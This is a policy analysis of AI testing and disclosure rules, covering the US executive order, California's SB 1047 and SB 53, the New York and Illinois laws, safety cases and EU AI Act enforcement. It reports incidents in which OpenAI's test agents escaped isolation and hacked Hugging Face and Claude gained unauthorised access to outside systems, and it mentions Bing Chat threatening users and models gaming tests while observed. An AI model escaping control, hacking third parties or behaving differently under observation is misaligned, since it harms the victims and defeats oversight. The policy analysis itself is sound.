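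The order was much weaker at getting companies to run new tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run for certain dangers, such as whether the model could help terrorists obtain biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself. A company that had not tested for biological weapons had nothing to report about them. The guidance might have pushed companies to run particular tests, but the order did not expressly require them to.

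In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have to tell BIS if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions could cover the topics in the order and anything else that bore on the model's safety or on national security. BIS would keep the answers confidential, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

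BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is very little for a business that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. BIS noted that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the rule was mainly a way to learn about the next generation of models.

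Critics had a better argument about the order's legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued in a brief that earlier presidents had used the Act for shortages and production crises, and that Congress had never meant it to regulate AI. BIS answered that arms manufacturers were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and what an enemy could do with them. This is a plausible reason to ask questions, but it would have been a weak basis for telling companies which models they could release. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) also criticised the use of computing power to decide which models to cover.

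President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By then, no court had settled the legal question and BIS had not finalised its rule. CIO Dive reported that Trump called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation. BIS's estimate of the hours makes the claim of excessive burden hard to accept, although companies may have worried more about what the government would do with their answers. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, far faster than the 40 years Congress took to rewrite the chemicals law. In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised new security fears, Trump changed course and set up a voluntary system of government access.

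### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made testing mandatory. The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, as well as expensive modified versions of them. It dealt with "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

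The bill would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and how the tests accounted for changes that someone might later make to the model. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluating it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The bill would therefore have covered much of the internal use that most AI rules miss.

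From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. A senior executive would have had to sign a statement for California's attorney general describing the harms the model might cause, and the company would have had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. The public would have seen redacted versions of the protocol and the audit, and the attorney general could have requested the full versions.

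SB 1047 also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but no official had to approve a model before release. The developer would judge the risk, and the attorney general would have to sue and persuade a court that the developer was wrong. The bill therefore gave the developer the burden of production and left the burden of persuasion with the state.

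The bill did make it legally risky for developers to test too little. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how rigorously it had investigated the dangers and whether its protocol was worse than its competitors'. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum for a first violation would be $10 million.

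An earlier version worked more like a penalty default. It offered a "limited duty exemption" to a developer that could give reasonable assurance that its model had no dangerous abilities. A California State Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, and the final bill did not include it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Some Democrats in Congress also opposed it. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren told Wiener that the standardised tests a developer would need did not exist yet. She also wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and that the bill largely ignored other harms for which there was ample evidence, such as discrimination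 and misinformation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

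Newsom was right that computing power is a crude measure of danger. He wanted to regulate systems according to their actual risks, but someone has to test a system to learn its risks, and SB 1047 would have required those tests. Regulators can spot some dangers from the setting in which a model is used, such as a hospital that uses one to make medical decisions. They cannot find a model that helps someone make a weapon this way, because that person may be using an ordinary chatbot at home. In 2025, after a report from an expert group, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

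### Whether evidence should come before rules

The veto was part of a wider argument about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. In the 2024 paper *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to far-reaching policies. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to learn from.

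There is a strong case for this position. A rule costs money from its first day, and it is hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around it. If a would-be terrorist can learn nothing from a model that he couldn't find with a search engine, restricting the model protects nobody. If scientists have not agreed on good tests, a law may force every developer to spend time on bad ones. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for gathering evidence through a registry, evaluations and incident reports, though they did not specify how regulators should get them.

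Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in February 2025 with *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguished substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argued that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge.

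Casper and colleagues' case depends on the claim that the evidence will not appear by itself. They cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which began threatening some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. They also cite standard legal advice, which warns companies that if an engineer describes a design flaw in an email, an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. A government that waits for evidence may therefore be relying on companies to volunteer information that their lawyers have told them not to write down.

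They proposed 15 measures. The table groups them by what each would contribute.

| Contribution | Measures |
|---|---|
| Government expertise | A public institute to study risks and evaluate systems |
| Disclosure of what developers know or do | Registration of models; basic facts and intended behaviour; plans to reduce risk; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures; access to these documents for the government and, with redactions, the public |
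| New evidence | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; monitoring after release; incident reports |
| Accountability and tracing | Comparison of developers' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers; labels on AI-generated content |

By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025 and partly adopted five more. The United States had fully adopted only one, the public institute. California added incident reports and whistleblower protection later that year, in SB 53.

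Casper and colleagues answered the worry about cost by arguing that process rules are usually much cheaper than substantive ones, and that the leading developers had already promised to do most of what the measures required. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours supports the first point for registration and reporting, but not for independent risk assessments, which may need weeks of expert work and special access to the model. The second point also weakens the case for the measures, because a rule that costs a company nothing extra may not produce much extra evidence. The benefit would come mostly from binding careless developers and companies that would otherwise drop a promise or hide a bad result.

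They dealt less well with the danger that bad rules will last. They answered a related objection, that information gathered now might lead to stricter laws later, by pointing out that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That is a good reply to a company that fears what its tests will show, but process rules can also be bad. A compulsory test can become useless as models change, while developers still have to run it and officials still treat a pass as reassuring. REACH was largely a process rule, and many companies submitted inadequate dossiers under it.

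Requiring evidence before regulation can be just as hard to undo. The 1976 chemicals law required grounds for concern before most tests, and that requirement lasted for decades after auditors had documented its results. It makes more sense to ask how easily somebody can change a rule once it stops working. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's computing threshold every year, which would have helped with one part of the problem.

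The line between process and substance is also less clear than Casper and colleagues suggest, because a rule that requires an assessment before release can delay a product, which a nutrition label rarely does. Still, the distinction helps in judging SB 1047. Lofgren's complaint about missing standards is a serious objection to punishing a developer for releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk". It is a much weaker objection to making the developer test the model and keep a record that others can check, since such records would help scientists develop the standards.

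*Pitfalls* also compares calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' tactics for delaying regulation. It points out that five of the 17 researchers had business ties that their article did not disclose. These undisclosed ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not show that its argument is wrong. By the mid-1960s scientists had a large body of evidence that smoking caused cancer, but in 2024 they had no comparable evidence about AI catastrophes, and people with no financial interest could reasonably disagree about what to do.

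### Making the developer argue that its model is safe

Two proposals from 2024 went further than process rules and would have required the developer to persuade the regulator. In one, the "affirmative safety" scheme of Wasil and colleagues, the regulator sets the limits on risk. Their illustrative limits were 1 in 100,000 for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. They took the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The AI limits do not specify a period, so a regulator could not apply them as they stand. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is very different from the same risk with each model release.

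Wasil and colleagues suggested several tests that could supply the evidence. In one, a novice helps to train a model, and an expert then checks whether it has learned the task or only how to satisfy the novice. In another, the developer receives perhaps 100 models that give identical answers and has to identify, by examining their inner workings, which ones follow instructions only when they seem to be under observation. Passing this test would be impressive evidence, but Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on models' inner workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

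Safety cases put a similar burden on the developer but let it choose its methods. Buhl and colleagues compared this approach with having the regulator write specific rules. Compliance with rules is easier to check, and rules give companies more certainty, but they go out of date, and the regulator has to know which precautions work. They concluded that safety cases suit frontier AI better, because the technology changes quickly and the few companies involved can afford the work.

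The simplest safety case claims that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. To judge it, a regulator would have to decide whether the developer had considered all the plausible routes to catastrophe, whether a model that failed the developer's tests could still give dangerous help, and whether the testers had enough access to bring out everything the model could do. The regulator would also need to know how much the model might improve after release. In the example that Buhl and colleagues sketched, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and has to write a new safety case when that margin runs out.

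This kind of argument stops working once a model does have dangerous abilities. The developer then has to show that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not misuse what it can do. In 2024, no well-established methods existed for showing either. Test results may also become less convincing as models get better at recognising a test and changing their behaviour to pass it.

A regulator would therefore need staff who understand both AI and risk assessment, which may mean paying more than the usual government salary. It would need the power to demand information, enough access to repeat some of the developer's tests, and secure storage for what it received. It would also have to tell developers in advance how strong an argument must be and give them a way to appeal.

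Buhl and colleagues warn that without capable reviewers, safety cases suffer from errors and confirmation bias. They cite Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people. He found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. One precaution is to pay an outside group to write a case that the system is dangerous.

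A government could also begin by requiring safety cases without giving the regulator power to block a release. Developers would then bear only the burden of production while officials learned how to judge the arguments. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, includes something similar to a safety case. Companies that sign it agree to explain to the EU's AI Office, which supervises them, why they consider a model's risks acceptable.

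## State laws of 2025 and 2026: disclosure of what developers choose to test

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three experts to help California find another approach. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group reported in June 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that follow much of its thinking. All three laws require developers to disclose more about their safety work but largely let each developer decide what to test.

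### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) did not support or oppose any particular bill. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, had earlier called for a high standard of evidence, but the report took a broad view of evidence that included simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as harms that had already happened. It also recommended policies that would generate evidence where little existed.

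The report called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state would rely on their expertise and require them to publish information about those models, which others would then check. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. They also wanted the state to be able to change the threshold for coverage and how it was measured.

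State legislators were moving away from liability when the report arrived, partly because of the fight over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it that September. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act late in 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026.

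### The three laws

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere.

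The table uses the text of the California law as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Information on how the three laws differ comes from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, and from MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, which describes the laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement.

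| | California (SB 53) | Main differences in New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Nearly the same definitions |
| What developers publish | A frontier AI framework, and a transparency report with each new model | New York requires a more detailed framework |
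| What goes only to the state | Incident reports, and summaries of risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months | Broadly similar |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours in New York |
| Independent audit | None | Illinois requires one for large developers |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation; only the attorney general can sue | Similar enforcement |

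RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, so SB 53 is the only one of the three with a substantial record.

### Creating evidence or disclosing it

A large developer in California has to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using models internally. If the developer voluntarily promises a test in its framework, the law requires it to run that test.

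SB 53 does not specify any tests. It sets no minimum for how hard testers must try to draw out a dangerous ability or how much access outside evaluators must have, and it does not define how much risk is too much. The law does require some evidence, because a developer could hardly describe how it assesses its models without assessing them, but how much evidence depends on the developer.

The transparency report adds less. In it, a large developer must summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part. The developer can report that no outsiders took part, and it can redact material to protect trade secrets or security. A frontier developer with revenue below the threshold only has to publish basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses.

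A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to customers or other outsiders. If it keeps a model for its own use, the public gets no report on it. The developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law does not specify what the assessment must cover.

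A developer cannot avoid SB 53's incident reports by leaving a test out of its framework, because incidents trigger the reports. But the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it can avoid reporting an incident by not noticing it. The report must give the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. SB 53 does not require the developer to investigate the cause.

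SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban makes published evidence more trustworthy but does not require developers to find out anything new.

Whistleblowers can help the state check what developers disclose. SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. Kodama and Chen point out that an older law protects any employee in California who reports a breach of the law. The main group left unprotected is employees outside the risk team who see something dangerous but legal.

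Under SB 53, if an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This is the only place where the law expressly puts the burden of persuasion on the developer. In a case about the safety of a model, the attorney general would have to prove the violation.

The Illinois audit comes closest to a duty to create evidence, because an outsider must examine the developer and reach a conclusion. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new profession of AI auditing time to grow. According to the California State Assembly analysis, those auditors would have checked whether developers were following their own safety protocols. An audit of that kind can show that a company skipped a test it had promised, but it is much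 less useful if the company never promised the test.

### What happens when a developer drops a test

Suppose a developer with revenue above $500 million has promised in its framework to run a trial before every major release. In the trial, novices attempt laboratory tasks related to biological weapons, some with the model's help and some without. The trial costs $2 million and takes two months. The developer decides to replace it with a written quiz that the model can finish in an afternoon.

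If the developer skips the trial, it breaks its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, half the cost of the trial. In the earlier example, which also involved a $2 million test, the penalty had to exceed $9 million before testing became the better choice. The fine alone would not be much of a deterrent, though a real company would also worry about its reputation and further violations.

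The developer can avoid the fine by changing its framework first. SB 53 then gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification and no official has to approve it, so the developer could write, for example, that the trial had become too slow for its release schedule.

The developer would publish a summary of the quiz results with its next model. It would have to avoid misleading the public about the risk, but the list of required contents does not cover tests the developer did not run. Because the 30 days begin with the change, the model could be on sale before outsiders learned that the developer had dropped the trial.

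New York requires a more detailed framework, which would make the change easier to spot, since readers can miss the removal of a vaguely described test. RAISE is otherwise close to SB 53, so the developer would probably not have to keep the trial in New York either. In Illinois, an auditor would have a good chance of catching a developer that skipped a promised trial. But if the developer had already removed the promise, an auditor who checked only compliance with the framework would have nothing to report.

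Requiring a developer to publish its reason for dropping a test still has some value, because employees, journalists and competitors can criticise that reason. Before these laws, a developer could quietly drop a test from a voluntary framework. SB 1047 would have gone further than these laws by letting courts compare the developer's protocol with its competitors'.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's effect on the public frameworks is hard to measure. The legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Developers post their frameworks on their own websites, and the law does not require them to file a copy with the state or register as a frontier developer.

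The number of incidents developers have reported is not public. Incident reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's annual reports begin on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

The public therefore knows most about an incident that SB 53 did not cover. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later alleged in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable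 Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording helps explain why. Developers have to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. They have to report theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt.

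The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents, and another company can suffer a serious cyberattack, without anyone having to file a report.

This is a milder version of the problem with the 1976 chemicals law. The state most needs to hear about near misses, because they may show how a catastrophe could happen, but SB 53 generally requires a report only when there is injury or extreme danger. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law before it passed, asked California in August to strengthen it.

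Bonta used other powers. He opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the beginning of October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company in mid-November. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to Derek Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

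No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true, but the case shows how little SB 53 contributes to the "verify" half of the idea. The law gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or test its models, so the state had to rely on an ordinary investigation after another company was hacked.

### The case for a light law, and its critics

John Bailey defends these laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents disclosure as a way to gather the information that later policy will need.

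Letting developers choose what to test has several advantages. A legislature that had written a list of tests into law in 2025 would probably have picked some that were useless a year later, whereas a developer can update its framework in weeks. The approach has also proved easier to pass than SB 1047, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well. If companies follow the strictest common standard everywhere they operate, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects, three states could set the practice nationwide unless the federal government overrides them.

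The speed of change is a weaker reason for leaving the choice of tests to developers, because a legislature could instead let an agency set and revise the tests. The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in SB 53's fixed definition of a reportable incident, which officials cannot widen without a new law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of an incident, and only the legislature can adopt the changes.

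In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, calls for a federal law that lets agencies set standards, including minimum safety measures, and stops companies from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily legislate on the subject again. A gap in a federal version of SB 53 might last much longer, as the flaws in the chemicals law did.

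Other critics focus on what California gave up. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry. After the Hugging Face attack, Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to reject the original bill, SB 1047. But that bill's rule on internal use exempted evaluations, so it might not have stopped OpenAI's agents. Its outside audits and broader duty to take reasonable care might have helped more.

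The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* examines how California should implement SB 53. It calls the law a critical first step and finds three main gaps. California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, the government needs enough information about serious incidents, and the state has to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and may speed it up dramatically. The report also advises officials to decide early which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents, because those choices may last for years.

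These recommendations come from people sympathetic to the approach. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this report and the 2025 one. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 group and also worked on this report, has since joined Anthropic. Their sympathy makes the report's criticisms more convincing, since all three gaps concern things that developers may not provide if the state just trusts them.

California's government has reached a similar conclusion. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing while training, developing and deploying a model, and report more kinds of incidents. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement.

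If the legislature adopted these recommendations, California would move from requiring disclosure to requiring testing. Newsom had already signed two laws that prepare for this. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Those standards could help prevent a repeat of the pesticide-testing scandals. Khari Johnson (2026) found in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory audits.

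### Sharing reports between states

Most states have no frontier AI law, and a model that a company uses only internally may concern officials outside the state that receives the reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulation. This would give them a secure channel without a new law or a new system.

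The proposal could help officials notice when several developers have the same problem, and it would spare companies from sending similar reports to many states. But more people would see sensitive descriptions of dangerous abilities. Each state would need staff who could understand the reports and keep them secret, and companies might write less if they expected dozens of governments to read them.

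California would find it harder to do the same. SB 53 lets the state pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but it does not mention other states. That permission does not cover the summaries on internal use, which are restricted to officials with a specific need to know. Even if the reports were shared more widely, they would still contain only what the developer had found or chosen to assess.

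## European Union, 2024 to 2026: mandatory evaluation and the first formal demands for information

California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and gives no official the power to test a model. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand safety information and test models itself. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also impose fines.

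### What providers have to do

A "provider" under the Act is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. According to the European Commission's summary, Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. They must also give some information to companies that build products on their models. These are mostly disclosure duties, although a provider must write the documentation even if it would not otherwise have done so.

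Article 55 also requires testing of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that providers of these models must address, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and then assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

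As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The duty to test therefore begins without anyone having to show that the model is dangerous.

The Act does not specify which tests a provider should run. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission has approved, fills in some of the detail. A company that signs the Code sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a new model on the market. The report contains the company's evaluation results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The results should describe the model when "fully elicited", meaning that testers have tried to bring out everything it can do.

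This is more demanding than the summary SB 53 requires. But the provider still runs the tests and writes the report, and it does not need the Office's approval before selling the model. REACH similarly relied on companies, and many of their dossiers were poor.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta was the most prominent company that had not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A provider that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

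### What the Commission must show before it acts

The table gives the condition for each power. It draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, the European Commission's *Article 92* and *Article 93*, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure.

| Power | What the Commission must show |
|---|---|
| Demand documents or information (Article 91) | It needs them to assess whether the provider complies with the Act |
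| Evaluate a model to check compliance (Article 92) | The information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient |
| Evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk (Article 92) | The model belongs to the systemic-risk group; the Act sets no minimum level of suspicion |
| Require measures to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
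| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Order urgent interim measures | There is a risk of serious damage, and the provider appears to have broken the Act |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the Act or defied a request, intentionally or negligently |

Under the 1976 US chemicals law, the EPA needed evidence of possible risk or of large-scale production and exposure before it could order tests. The AI Office can ask for information without any finding about danger. To evaluate a model for compliance, it has to show only that the provider's information is insufficient. The Commission needs evidence of a serious risk later, when it wants the provider to change something, and by then it could already have run an evaluation to look for that evidence.

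The Office must still consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before an evaluation. A request for access to a model must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. A provider that finds the reasons weak may well challenge them in court, as the Vinyl Institute did when EPA left its reasoning out of a test order.

EPA can order a company to run and pay for a particular study, but neither Article 91 nor Article 92 expressly lets the AI Office order a provider to run a new test. The articles let it obtain information or test the model itself. The Commission's power to demand compliance measures refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not to Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. If a provider has skipped an important test, the Commission may therefore have to run it itself or fine the provider for failing to evaluate the model properly.

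The Commission has given itself very broad access for its own tests. Under the implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, it can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, which seems to cover filters and caps on requests. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing.

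### The fine for refusing

A provider that ignores a request faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety rules. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets this maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also applies to a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has required. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the article contains no such reduction.

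A lower fine for refusing to answer would encourage companies that had something to hide to refuse. Under such a rule, a company with €20 billion in turnover could have risked €200 million by refusing, when answering might have exposed it to a fine of €600 million. Under the actual text, it risks €600 million either way.

These fines are also large enough to affect whether a provider tests. Even the smallest provider can face a fine of €15 million, well above the $9 million at which testing became the better choice in the earlier worked example. But these are maximums, and the Commission has to discover the failure before it can impose a fine.

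The Commission then bears the burden of proving the infringement. It sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The model can stay on sale during the proceedings unless the Commission restricts it.

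### The first requests

The AI Office used its new power about three weeks after receiving it. The first letters date from 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

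Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Most of them may not have had to answer questions about safety. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. Those questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

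Only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had not needed to write to all of them because it was already in close contact with some. She did not name the recipients. The Commission asked the recipients how they stopped people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how they monitored its use after release, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and what they did with outside safety recommendations.

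Most of these questions concern what a company already does, so a provider could answer without running a new evaluation.

The Act sets no standard deadline, but each request must include one, which the Commission can extend if the provider gives good reasons and the delay would not harm the investigation. Euractiv reported that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. Article 101 does not require a second request before a fine, so the second request looks like a procedural choice.

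### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

Agents from two companies had broken into other organisations' systems before the Office received its powers. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

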